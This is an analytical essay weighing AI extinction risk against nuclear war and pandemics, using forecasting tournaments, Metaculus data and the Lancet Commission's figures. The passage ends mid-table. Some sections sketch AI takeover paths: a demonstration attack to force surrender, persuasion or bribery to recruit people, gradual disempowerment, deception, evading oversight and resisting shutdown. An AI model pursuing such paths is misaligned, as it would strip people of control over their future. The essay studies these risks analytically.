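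Walsh ranks nuclear war above biological weapons, whereas the RAND team took pathogens more seriously. They are mostly answering different questions. Walsh thinks today's arsenals could perhaps kill half of humanity, mainly through famine, so his fourth scenario is not extinction, despite the headline. Nuclear war may well be both more probable than a biological disaster and less likely to kill everyone.

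The essay *When Bits Split Atoms* argues that most of the risk from AI lies in nuclear weapons. This claim is defensible if the measure is deaths over the next few years, because the weapons are already in place and a frightened government could use them within minutes. It is much harder to defend for extinction, given what Vermeer's team found.

Walsh's list gives limited support to the idea that AI would need an existing weapon to cause a catastrophe. Only two of his five scenarios involve such a weapon, and the scenario he considers most likely is not one of them.

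### Taking control before killing anyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, published a reply to RAND a month after the study. It argued that Vermeer's team was wrong to test whether AI could kill everyone, because people who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants, and the Netherlands then surrendered.

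According to the Observatory, an AI system might need to do no more than that. Once it was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed, because nobody would be able to take control back. It might order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a pretext. The Observatory also thought that an AI system might not need the capable robots that RAND's team thought necessary, because it could get help by spreading persuasive stories or using stolen money to hire people.

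A reader objected that this changes the subject, because RAND had deliberately studied only ways of killing everyone. The reader is right about the study's scope. But if the usual fear is that an AI system would take control first, that fear isn't answered by showing that the system would struggle to kill 8 billion people who were free to hide and fight back.

The example of Rotterdam is weaker than it looks. The Germans bombed the city after several days of fighting, when they already had an army in the country, and foreign armies drove them out five years later. The example therefore shows that an attacker can win control with few deaths, but not that the control will last. The Observatory could answer that no foreign armies would remain after a worldwide takeover, but that holds only if the takeover reached everyone, which is much harder than defeating one small country.

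The Germans also needed bombers, because a threat works only if people believe that someone can carry it out. An AI system that took power by force would likewise need weapons, even if it hardly used them. The sceptic's first claim, that AI needs some physical means, is therefore partly right. But it does not follow that estimates for nuclear war and pandemics already include the risk. If an AI system took over the world with one demonstration attack that killed a few thousand people, no forecaster would count it as a nuclear catastrophe or a pandemic. It would still be an existential catastrophe by the definition in Ord's book, provided people could never regain control.

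The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems are not capable of making humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to become much better at planning for long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. RAND's list also emphasizes deception and physical access, but it adds the aim of killing everyone and the ability to run without human maintenance. An AI system could keep people alive while it needed them to maintain its machines.

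### Losing influence without a weapon

People might also lose control without anyone attacking them, a possibility some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Ordinary people have influence today partly because companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and armies need soldiers. If AI systems gradually came to do most of this work better and more cheaply, a company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that did not, and a ministry's officials might no longer be able to check the advice they were getting. Each step would look sensible to whoever took it. After enough of them, governments and companies would no longer depend on people, and people might have no practical way to reverse the change.

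This could happen without a nuclear weapon, a pathogen or an AI system that aims to kill people. If the change were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe that is not counted under any older hazard.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a more deliberate version, in which people use AI for persuasion and surveillance on a scale never seen before, and totalitarian regimes spread by soft power. It also says governments might introduce surveillance to stop people from misusing dangerous AI, then extend it to everything else.

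Walsh's fifth scenario is similar but ends in collapse instead of quiet dependence. He imagines AI causing mass unemployment, filling the news with falsehoods, polarising politics and replacing friends with artificial companions, until society breaks down and can no longer support human life "at any scale". He does not explain the last step. Societies have broken down many times, and some people have always survived by farming or moving away. A general collapse would also shut down the data centres, which would stop AI from making things worse.

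The gradual loss of influence is easier to believe, because it needs no collapse and everyone involved would have ordinary motives. It is harder to show that the loss would be permanent. People may notice it while they still have votes, and the friction that Walsh describes would slow it down, but a slow change gives them no single disaster to react to. I think gradual loss of influence is the strongest reply to the claim that AI can only do harm through older weapons, but it supports a high ranking only for someone who counts lasting disempowerment as a catastrophe even if it kills nobody.

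### Counting by weapon or by cause

Many of the remaining cases involve an older weapon, so where to count them depends on whether one classifies a disaster by its means (what killed people) or its initiating cause (what set it in motion). If an AI system starts a nuclear war, nuclear weapons are the means and AI is the initiating cause.

Imagine 20 possible catastrophes, all equally likely and equally deadly. The numbers are invented:

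- 6 nuclear wars in which AI plays no part
- 5 nuclear wars that AI starts
- 2 pandemics in which AI plays no part
- 4 pandemics that AI makes possible
- 3 catastrophes that AI causes without either weapon

The table shows four ways to count them.

| Way of counting | Nuclear war | Pandemics | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By means | 11 | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| By initiating cause | 6 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
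| By every contributor | 11 | 6 | 12 | 29 |
| Half to each of two contributors | 8.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 20 |

Nuclear war ranks first and AI last when the catastrophes are counted by means, but AI has more than the other two combined when the same catastrophes are counted by initiating cause. The third row adds up to 29 because 9 of the catastrophes involve both AI and an older weapon and are counted twice. Splitting those nine equally brings the total back to 20 and puts nuclear war slightly ahead, but there is no particular reason to give each contributor exactly half.

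The initiating cause isn't always obvious. In the second row, all four pandemics that AI makes possible are counted under AI. But if a terrorist asked a chatbot for help, it would be at least as natural to say that the terrorist started the pandemic. Ord does something close to this, because he keeps the AI row of his table for systems with the wrong goals. If those four cases are counted under pandemics instead, AI still leads, but by much less, with 8 against 6 each for nuclear war and pandemics.

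The groups can also count too few catastrophes. Nuclear specialists might leave out wars that AI starts, assuming that AI specialists will include them, while AI specialists include only disasters that involve no other weapon. If pandemic specialists did the same as the nuclear specialists, the three groups would report 6, 2 and 3, a total of 11, and no group would count the other nine of the 20 catastrophes. The total for the same 20 catastrophes can therefore range from 11 to 29, depending on what each group assumes about the others.

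### What surveys have asked

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute told forecasters to count an event as a nuclear catastrophe only if nuclear weapons were a "proximate cause", meaning roughly a direct one. To test this, the organisers suggested imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed to work. If the disaster would still have been almost as likely, the weapons were not a proximate cause. A panel of experts would decide any case on which reasonable people disagreed.

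Under this test, a nuclear war that an AI system starts counts as a nuclear catastrophe, since the deaths would not have happened if the bombs had failed. It also counts as an AI catastrophe if the war would not have happened without the AI. A forecaster who applied the test to both hazards would count the war twice, as in the third row of the table.

It's hard to tell how much double counting matters in practice. The superforecasters' median estimates for biological, nuclear, AI and natural non-biological catastrophes by 2100 add up to about 8%, and their estimate for all catastrophes together was about 9%. Heavy double counting would probably have pushed the sum above the total. There could still be some, because the total also covers other causes and medians don't have to add up.

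In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, 468 forecasters gave a 25% chance in June 2026 that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". On the matching question about nuclear war, a smaller group had said 26% in October 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the forecasts are more than a year and a half apart and someone who expects an AI system to start a nuclear war could reasonably say that the catastrophe was "due to" either AI or nuclear war.

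An older set of forecasts from the same series gave 34% to AI, 30% to nuclear war, 11% to natural pandemics, 6% to climate change, 3% to nanotechnology and 21% to other causes. These add up to 105% even without engineered pathogens, whereas the full list should total 100% if every catastrophe had only one cause. Double counting may explain the excess, but there are more ordinary explanations. Commenters on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* noted that different people answer each Metaculus question, and that forecasts for separate hazards by 2100 can overlap because more than one catastrophe might happen, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060.

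The 2008 survey in Oxford had separate questions about deaths from "all nuclear wars" and from superintelligent AI. On a plain reading, a nuclear war that such an AI started belongs in both answers. Some respondents may have counted it under nuclear war, some under AI and some under both, so the medians may not all measure the same thing.

Researchers who list hazards also categorize them differently. RAND (2024) assessed six threats for the US government, listing AI, nuclear war and severe pandemics separately. It put diseases that come from synthetic biology with pandemics, classifying them by the means of harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts wars that AI causes or worsens as AI risks, including wars in which automated systems undermine nuclear deterrence. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke leave the category open by asking whether military AI could "constitute or contribute to" a global catastrophe.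 They describe six ways in which AI in or around nuclear command systems, or in attacks on them, could make escalation more likely. Their question is better for understanding how a disaster might happen, although it doesn't produce a ranking.

Catastrophes that need no weapon are particularly hard to cover in surveys. When the Forecasting Research Institute planned a later study of disagreements about AI, its researchers wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's. One of them, Jhrosenberg, explained in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that they struggled to say how anyone would check whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had arrived or humanity had lost its long-term potential. A forecasting question needs an event that observers can confirm. Extinction and a sharp fall in population are easy to define, but a slow loss of influence is not. A survey that asks only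 about deaths will therefore miss much of what some people fear from AI, making the risk from AI look smaller compared with nuclear war.

### What each way of counting means for policy

Counting a catastrophe by the means used draws attention to the weapons, and Vermeer's advice takes this approach. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for new diseases, because these would reduce the risk of extinction whether or not AI was involved. He also supports research on AI safety, partly because it would help with smaller and more certain harms, but he opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits. The Observatory thought his team's approach amounted to waiting to see what happened, and called that irresponsible.

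Counting catastrophes by initiating cause draws attention to AI, so governments would concentrate on testing new models for dangerous abilities, ensuring that people can shut systems down, and keeping AI out of decisions about launching weapons. These measures would also help against catastrophes that need no weapon, which arms control and disease surveillance cannot prevent. They would not help against wars and pandemics in which AI plays no part.

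The row of the table that adds up to 29 is the most useful for deciding what to prevent. It shows that abolishing nuclear weapons would prevent up to 11 of the 20 catastrophes, and that removing the danger from AI would prevent up to 12. The actual numbers could be lower, because an AI system without access to nuclear weapons might use a pathogen instead, and a government that went to war on an AI system's bad advice might have gone to war anyway.

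The two approaches also overlap when each is only partly effective. Suppose that one programme would stop half of all nuclear wars and another would stop half of all catastrophes that involve AI. Alone, the first prevents 5.5 catastrophes and the second prevents 6. Together they prevent 10.25, not 11.5, if they work independently, because both would have stopped some of the same wars started by AI. A government that added the separate benefits would overestimate the total, but the two programmes together would still prevent many more catastrophes than either would alone.

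That is an argument for spreading the effort. Another contributor to the debate about nuclear risk thought most paths from AI to extinction pass through other catastrophes, and suggested working on those as well in case efforts to make AI safe are unsuccessful. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar combination, based on exercises RAND ran on how the US government might handle a crisis involving advanced AI. Their proposals include monitoring the proliferation of dangerous capabilities, better biological surveillance and early warning, and stronger intelligence work.

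Governments usually divide such work between agencies, and each needs to know which disasters it is responsible for. Health officials have to treat the sick and slow a pandemic whoever made the pathogen, so it makes sense for them to plan by means. An AI regulator has to plan by cause, because it can act only on AI systems. Each might leave the mixed cases to the other. In the invented example those cases are nearly half of the total, and a government could prepare carefully for the other 11 without anyone noticing that the mixed cases had been left out.

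## Counting catastrophes that fall short of extinction

The 20 invented catastrophes in that example were all equally deadly, but real ones would not be. Nuclear war seems more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but less likely to kill everyone. Anyone who ranks the two therefore has to choose a death-toll threshold, or decide how much worse extinction is than a disaster that most people survive.

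The 2008 survey in Oxford showed this pattern, but it was informal and so is weak evidence. A more careful exercise 14 years later found the same reversal between AI and nuclear war.

### The 2022 tournament

That exercise was the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers wanted both experts on the hazards and superforecasters, who had a record of accuracy about the near future. Anderson counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. They made forecasts alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the distant questions they rewarded people who correctly predicted other participants' answers.

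The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the superforecasters' median estimates for the period to 2100, with the second column divided by the first to give the last:

| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction | Share of catastrophes that end in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
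| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. The order reverses because they thought an AI catastrophe was roughly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to leave almost nobody alive (last column). This fits the argument that a hostile AI system could keep pursuing survivors.

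Whether natural or engineered pandemics rank higher also depends on the threshold. The superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and engineered ones 0.8%. Ord thought engineered pandemics were more than 300 times as likely as natural ones to cause an existential catastrophe.

A threshold of 10% also leaves out a great deal of harm. The smallest war in Xia's famine study would kill about 280 million people, or 3.5% of humanity, so the tournament would not have counted it. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity over 20 years would not have counted either.

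The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how accurate participants were on questions that have since been resolved. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it was more accurate than extending past trends. Participants who were accurate about the near future were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. The results are a reason to prefer the group's median to one person's guess, but they can't show whether the median for extinction is right.

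### How much worse extinction would have to be

Count a catastrophe that people survive as 1 unit of harm and extinction as W units. The chance of a catastrophe short of extinction is the first column of the table minus the second, which gives 1.75% for AI and 3.926% for nuclear war. (Subtracting one median from another is only approximate.) In hundredths of a unit, the expected harm is then:

- AI: 1.75 + 0.38W
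- Nuclear war: 3.926 + 0.074W

On these figures, AI is worse than nuclear war when 0.306W is greater than 2.176, which means that extinction must be more than about 7.1 times as bad as a lesser catastrophe (W > 7.1). Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should therefore rank AI first, while someone who thinks it is five times as bad should rank nuclear war first.

For someone who cares only about the number of deaths, W depends only on the share of humanity that the lesser catastrophe kills. If it kills 10%, extinction kills ten times as many people, so W is 10. If it kills 20%, W is 5. The table gives expected deaths for a population of 8 billion.

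| Share killed by a lesser catastrophe | W | Expected deaths from AI | Expected deaths from nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 44 million | 37 million |
| 14% | 7.1 | 50 million | 50 million |
| 20% | 5 | 58 million | 69 million |
| 33% | 3 | 77 million | 111 million |

AI ranks first only if the average catastrophe short of extinction kills less than 14% of humanity. A catastrophe must kill at least 10% of people to count, so the average must be higher than that, and the middle war in Xia's study would kill about a third. Someone who counts only deaths and trusts the superforecasters therefore has good reason to rank nuclear war first.

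This assumes that lesser catastrophes kill the same share of people whichever hazard causes them. If lesser nuclear catastrophes killed a third of humanity on average, lesser AI catastrophes would have to kill about 57% for the two hazards to have the same expected death toll. That is possible, but nobody has modelled a lesser AI catastrophe the way Xia modelled famine.

The break-even point also depends heavily on the estimate for extinction from AI. If that estimate were 1% instead of 0.38%, AI would rank first whenever W was more than 3. At 0.1%, W would have to be more than 73. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe were 2% instead of 4%, AI would rank first for anyone who thinks extinction is at least as bad as a lesser catastrophe. The tournament's AI specialists gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing extinction, which would put it first for both catastrophe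 and extinction.

### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Forecasters on Metaculus disagree with the superforecasters about catastrophes short of extinction. In their Ragnarök series, they estimate that if the world's population falls by at least 10%, AI is almost as likely as nuclear war to be the cause (25% versus 26%).

Metaculus' forecasts can't be used directly in the break-even calculation because they don't include the share of these catastrophes that would end in extinction. If we use the superforecasters' shares, 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war, the break-even is about 1.25. AI would then cause more expected deaths than nuclear war unless the average catastrophe short of extinction killed over 80% of humanity.

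Two groups of forecasters could agree about how often each kind of catastrophe ends in extinction and still disagree about which hazard would kill more people. They would disagree because one group thinks nuclear war is almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, and the other thinks the two hazards are about equally likely to do so. The two Metaculus answers come from different years, so they can't settle which group is right.

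### Counting people not yet born

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the larger difference was between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because survivors of the first could rebuild, and human history might continue for a very long time.

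Someone who cares equally about everyone who would otherwise be born this century has reason to rank AI first, even without sharing Parfit's concern for the distant future. A lesser catastrophe that killed 20% of humanity would kill 1.6 billion people. If births, now about 130 million a year, then fell by a fifth and recovered steadily over 50 years, about 650 million people would never be born, bringing the total loss to 2.25 billion. For AI to rank equal with nuclear war, extinction would have to mean the loss of 7.1 times as many people, or 16 billion. The 8 billion people alive today are half of that, and the next 60 years or so of births would make up the rest.

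Counting more generations soon makes little further difference. As W grows, lesser catastrophes matter less, and AI's lead over nuclear war approaches the ratio of their extinction estimates, 0.38 to 0.074, or about 5 to 1. On the superforecasters' figures, even a person who cares about the next million years should think AI only about five times as bad as nuclear war, compared with a hundred times in Ord's table.

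That limit assumes that humanity always recovers from a lesser catastrophe. If 14% of lesser AI and nuclear catastrophes ended in permanent collapse, the two risks would again rank equally for someone who cared mainly about the distant future. That share seems high for nuclear war, since most wars of this size would leave many countries able to rebuild. It may be more plausible for AI, because the survivors might have permanently lost control of the world. A higher share for AI would increase its lead. The tournament's questions also left out any takeover that killed fewer than a tenth of people.

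Some philosophers reject this calculation because they think a person who never exists has lost nothing. They could still believe that extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths, perhaps because it would end every language, science and family. But they would need some such reason to rank AI first on the superforecasters' figures, because nuclear war would probably rank above AI if only deaths counted.

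### The Lancet Commission's list

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health counts lost years of healthy life instead of catastrophes. Its 35 members, who include specialists in health, economics, security and technology, examined hundreds of possible threats and published their report in October 2026. They used disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death, so a person who dies at 40 instead of 80 loses about 40 DALYs.

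According to Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026), a threat qualified for the Commission's list of 17 if, on current trends, it would cause the loss of more than 1 billion disability-adjusted life years by 2100, roughly the harm of two Covid-19 pandemics. Threats that could cause extinction, such as nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, also qualified.

The Commission's headline figures measure something narrower than the size of each threat. They give the "amenable" DALYs, the gap between the best and worst plausible futures that its members modelled, which is their estimate of how much harm people could still prevent. A threat that nobody could do anything about would have a figure of zero, however deadly it was. For AI and nuclear conflict the figures also take account of probability, according to The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent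 loss of 1.89 billion years*. These are some of them:

| Threat | Amenable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

On these figures AI is only 11% ahead of nuclear conflict, and obesity is more than twice as harmful as either. Obesity could not appear in the tournament's results, because it kills steadily rather than within a five-year period. A short window makes sudden disasters look like the only serious ones, and the Commission's 75-year window corrects for that.

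The Commission did not intend to rank the threats. According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, an accompanying editorial described the report's purpose as encouraging countries to act. However, the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* advertised "A New Framework for Prioritizing Action". The threats also overlap, so their figures cannot be added together.

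The low figure for climate change is the benefit of holding warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C, mostly through less extreme heat and air pollution. The higher temperature matches the IPCC's central estimate for SSP5-8.5, a scenario that climate modellers have now dropped as implausible, so the calculation probably overstates how much warming policy can still prevent. But Infobae reports that the Commission could not fully count the effects of drought, water shortages, failed harvests and migration, which are the harms that worry Kemp most.

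The label "malicious use" is misleading too, because the category covers misalignment, which can cause harm that no person intends, as well as AI-designed pathogens. According to Common Dreams, the Commission includes the loss of control through "agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", which might come to seek people's "disempowerment or elimination" as a step towards some other goal. The category also overlaps with nuclear conflict, since the Commission lists AI using nuclear weapons among the ways a nuclear conflict could start.

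The Commission's choice of risks depended partly on which forecasts existed. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that the Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are very unlikely this century. It left out mirror life because nobody has created it and it is too early to estimate the harm. Nobody has created an AI system that could end humanity either, but the Commission could include AI because forecasters had already estimated its risk. Those estimates don't necessarily rest on better evidence than a guess about mirror life would.

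### Where the Commission's AI figure comes from

The Commission had no past AI catastrophe to work from, so it relied on the tournament's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI. Anderson gives these as 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists. Citing both the Commission and the tournament therefore counts the same forecasters twice.

As a rough calculation, if AI killed all 8 billion people alive today and each lost 50 years of healthy life, the loss would be 400 billion DALYs. The superforecasters' 0.4% chance of this gives an expected loss of 1.6 billion DALYs, and the specialists' 3% chance gives 12 billion. Lesser AI disasters would add to both numbers, but the Commission's 10.4 billion still looks much closer to the specialists' view than to the superforecasters'.

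The figure also equals the difference between the two, since 2.6% of 400 billion is 10.4 billion. This may be a coincidence, because 50 years per death is only a round guess. But the Commission's figures are gaps between a best and a worst future, and using the superforecasters' odds for one and the specialists' for the other would have been natural. If it did this, its AI figure measures how much two groups of forecasters disagreed rather than preventable harm. CNN quotes the Commission as finding "wide divergence" between forecasters on AI.

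The nuclear figure is also hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' odds. The Commission estimates that action to prevent nuclear conflict could save 133 million lives. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 4%, and action could eliminate that risk, the average catastrophe would have to kill 3.3 billion people, more than the middle war in Xia's study would kill. The Commission probably assumed a higher chance of war, very deadly wars, or both. Its figures also work out at about 70 DALYs per death, which is more years than most people alive today have left, so they presumably include a lot of illness and hunger among survivors.

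Both figures are so uncertain that the 11% gap between them is meaningless. The near tie is still informative because the gap in Ord's table is hundredfold. AI and nuclear conflict come out about equal when measured by lost health, even if the Commission relied mostly on specialists who are far more worried about AI than the superforecasters are.

The odds for AI are also four years old. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and forecasters might answer very differently today. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Anderson. Someone who agreed with Hubinger would not need a break-even calculation, because 10% is more than double the superforecasters' estimate for a nuclear catastrophe of any size.

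Even if the odds were known exactly, DALYs would not capture what Parfit cared about. They count the years that living people lose, so extinction registers only as a very large number of early deaths, and they leave out the billions who would never be born. Dockrill explains that the Commission even expects education to reduce the burden of disease partly by slowing population growth, since fewer people means less illness. This is a sensible way to plan health services, but a measure that can improve because there are fewer people can't be used to judge human extinction.

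The Commission seems to have recognised the problem, because it set AI and nuclear conflict apart from the other 15 threats as the two that could cause extinction. This in effect gives extinction extra weight without saying how much. If all of AI's 10.4 billion DALYs came from extinction, treating extinction as 2.2 times as bad as the deaths it involves would be enough to rank AI level with obesity.

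## Whether specialists overrate the hazard they study

In the Lancet Commission's two sets of odds for extinction from AI, the AI specialists' figure was more than seven times the superforecasters'. Nuclear and biological specialists also gave their own hazards higher odds than the superforecasters did. Sceptics often explain such gaps by saying that people who study a danger exaggerate it. If so, the high estimates for AI deserve less weight, but a fair critic has to test that explanation in all three fields.

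### How a field might exaggerate its own hazard

People who fear a hazard are more likely to study it for a living. A student who thinks misaligned AI is a fantasy will probably choose another field, so a survey of AI risk researchers will miss most of the doubters. The same may be true of nuclear winter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* quotes a team of forecasters who noticed that most nuclear winter research seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control. The team could not tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening results or followed from them. The most reassuring study of soot came from a weapons laboratory, so a suspicious reader could discount that too.

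Money and status may add to the effect, because a field attracts more grants and attention if its subject seems important. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that experts have "career incentives to exaggerate the value of guild-defining knowledge", but that prudent experts know too many false alarms would damage their credibility. In AI the incentives are mixed, since some charities pay people to study the danger but companies pay many more people to build the technology.

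Constantly studying a danger could make it seem more likely than it is. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more probable if they can easily picture it, and someone who works on AI takeover scenarios can picture every step. But specialists also learn about safeguards and failed attempts, which could lower their estimates.

Specialists may worry more because they know more, rather than because they are biased. Either could make their estimates higher than outsiders', so the gap alone can't show which is the cause.

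### Specialists and outsiders on each hazard

The table gives the median estimates of extinction by 2100 from the 2022 tournament. It compares superforecasters with the specialists in each hazard.

| Hazard | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 | 0.5 |

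The gap between specialists' and superforecasters' estimates is largest for AI in percentage points. As a ratio, it is about the same for AI and nuclear war and much larger for pathogens. AI specialists stand out more on catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. Their estimate was 5.6 times the superforecasters' (12% against 2.13%), while nuclear specialists' estimate was twice the superforecasters' (8% against 4%).

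The figure for pathogens is the least reliable. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk*, 14 biological specialists completed the survey before the tournament and only seven completed the one after it. Discussion did not bring the two groups' estimates closer. The superforecasters' final estimate was about a tenth of their original one, while the specialists' rose slightly.

Nuclear specialists and experts in other subjects both put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%, so there is no sign that the specialists inflated that figure more than the other experts did. The specialists did give extinction a higher chance (0.55% against 0.19%), but researchers who study existential risk in general gave it 0.7%. This suggests that a general concern with extinction affects these estimates at least as much as loyalty to one's own subject.

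There is good evidence that people concerned about AI were overrepresented among the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a comment on its announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its members see AI as a leading danger. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

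Some of the AI specialists may not have known much about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. Still, the specialists' median is better described as the view of people who had published on AI risk than of AI researchers.

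For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) took more care to find a range of opinion. They advertised through professional bodies, emailed 514 nuclear specialists, and asked people to nominate two colleagues who would agree with them and two who would not. Participants needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The experts gave a nuclear catastrophe a 5% chance and the superforecasters 1%. This fivefold gap is close to the one for AI catastrophes in the tournament, although the nuclear survey set a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths. So AI specialists are not unusual in being several times more worried than superforecasters about the hazard they study.

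The nuclear experts also expected more from remedies than the superforecasters did. They thought a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis would cut the risk by 25%, while the superforecasters expected 15%. Specialists may overrate both the problem they study and its solutions, but those who have studied past crises may also have good reason to value such a network.

Members of the American public were more worried than either group, with a median of 10%. They had no careers to protect, so people can give high estimates without a professional motive. However, the public's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, a survey run alongside the 2022 tournament found that asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the public's estimates by a factor of about a million. An institute employee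 replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it would be smaller among the tournament's participants.

### A test over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts and non-experts which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could score all the answers. If experts' careers led them to exaggerate the risk of nuclear proliferation, they should have raised more false alarms than the non-experts.

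Experts and non-experts both overestimated nuclear proliferation, but experts did so less. When experts said that a country was more likely than not to acquire nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), compared with 45% for non-experts (37 of 83).

The experts were also less worried about nuclear war. In 1997 they put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the non-experts put it at 13%. Over a century the two groups almost agreed, at 40% and 42%. Beliefs about deterrence mattered much more than expertise. People who thought deterrence was fragile gave far higher estimates of nuclear war than those who thought it was robust.

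Expertise did not help with every subject. In 1997 Tetlock also asked which national borders would change, and specialists in border disputes were no more accurate than other people. Both groups underestimated how many would change, so the specialists did not exaggerate there either.

The study included only four proliferation experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997. It also covers a subject on which experts get feedback that extinction researchers never get, because a country either tests a bomb or doesn't.

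There is some evidence that the lack of feedback matters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that supports their views, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. But superforecasters who dismiss a distant danger can't soon be proved wrong either.

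### Bringing the two sides together

Four months of discussion in the tournament changed neither side's views much, though specialists should have been able to persuade the superforecasters if they simply knew more. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024) describes the study.

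In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They exchanged arguments and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about the rest of the century.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. This gap, a factor of almost 170, is much wider than in the tournament, partly because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. Neither figure therefore represents the typical specialist or superforecaster.

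Neither group moved far towards the other. Even the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. So the two sides could watch the same events until 2030 and still disagree almost as much as before.

In Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), Matthews argued that a lack of information could not explain the dispute, because the participants had seen so much new material and so many opposing arguments. They differed mainly over what AI would do in the long run and who had the burden of proof. A sceptic might point out that humanity has survived every earlier technology and ask for strong evidence that AI is different. Someone who is worried might think that creating something more capable than people is dangerous by default, and so want evidence that it is safe. Both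 could accept the same facts and still think the other had failed to make a case.

The groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to be about timing. But this question also includes outcomes well short of extinction, which makes it easier to agree on.

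The study gives little support to the idea that specialists worry only because they have never heard a good objection. It can't rule out selection, since people who enter a field because of their worldview would also keep it through two months of argument.

### Who has been right about AI so far

The Forecasting Research Institute looked at four of the tournament's questions about AI progress that now have answers. Three were about standard tests and one was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

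| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
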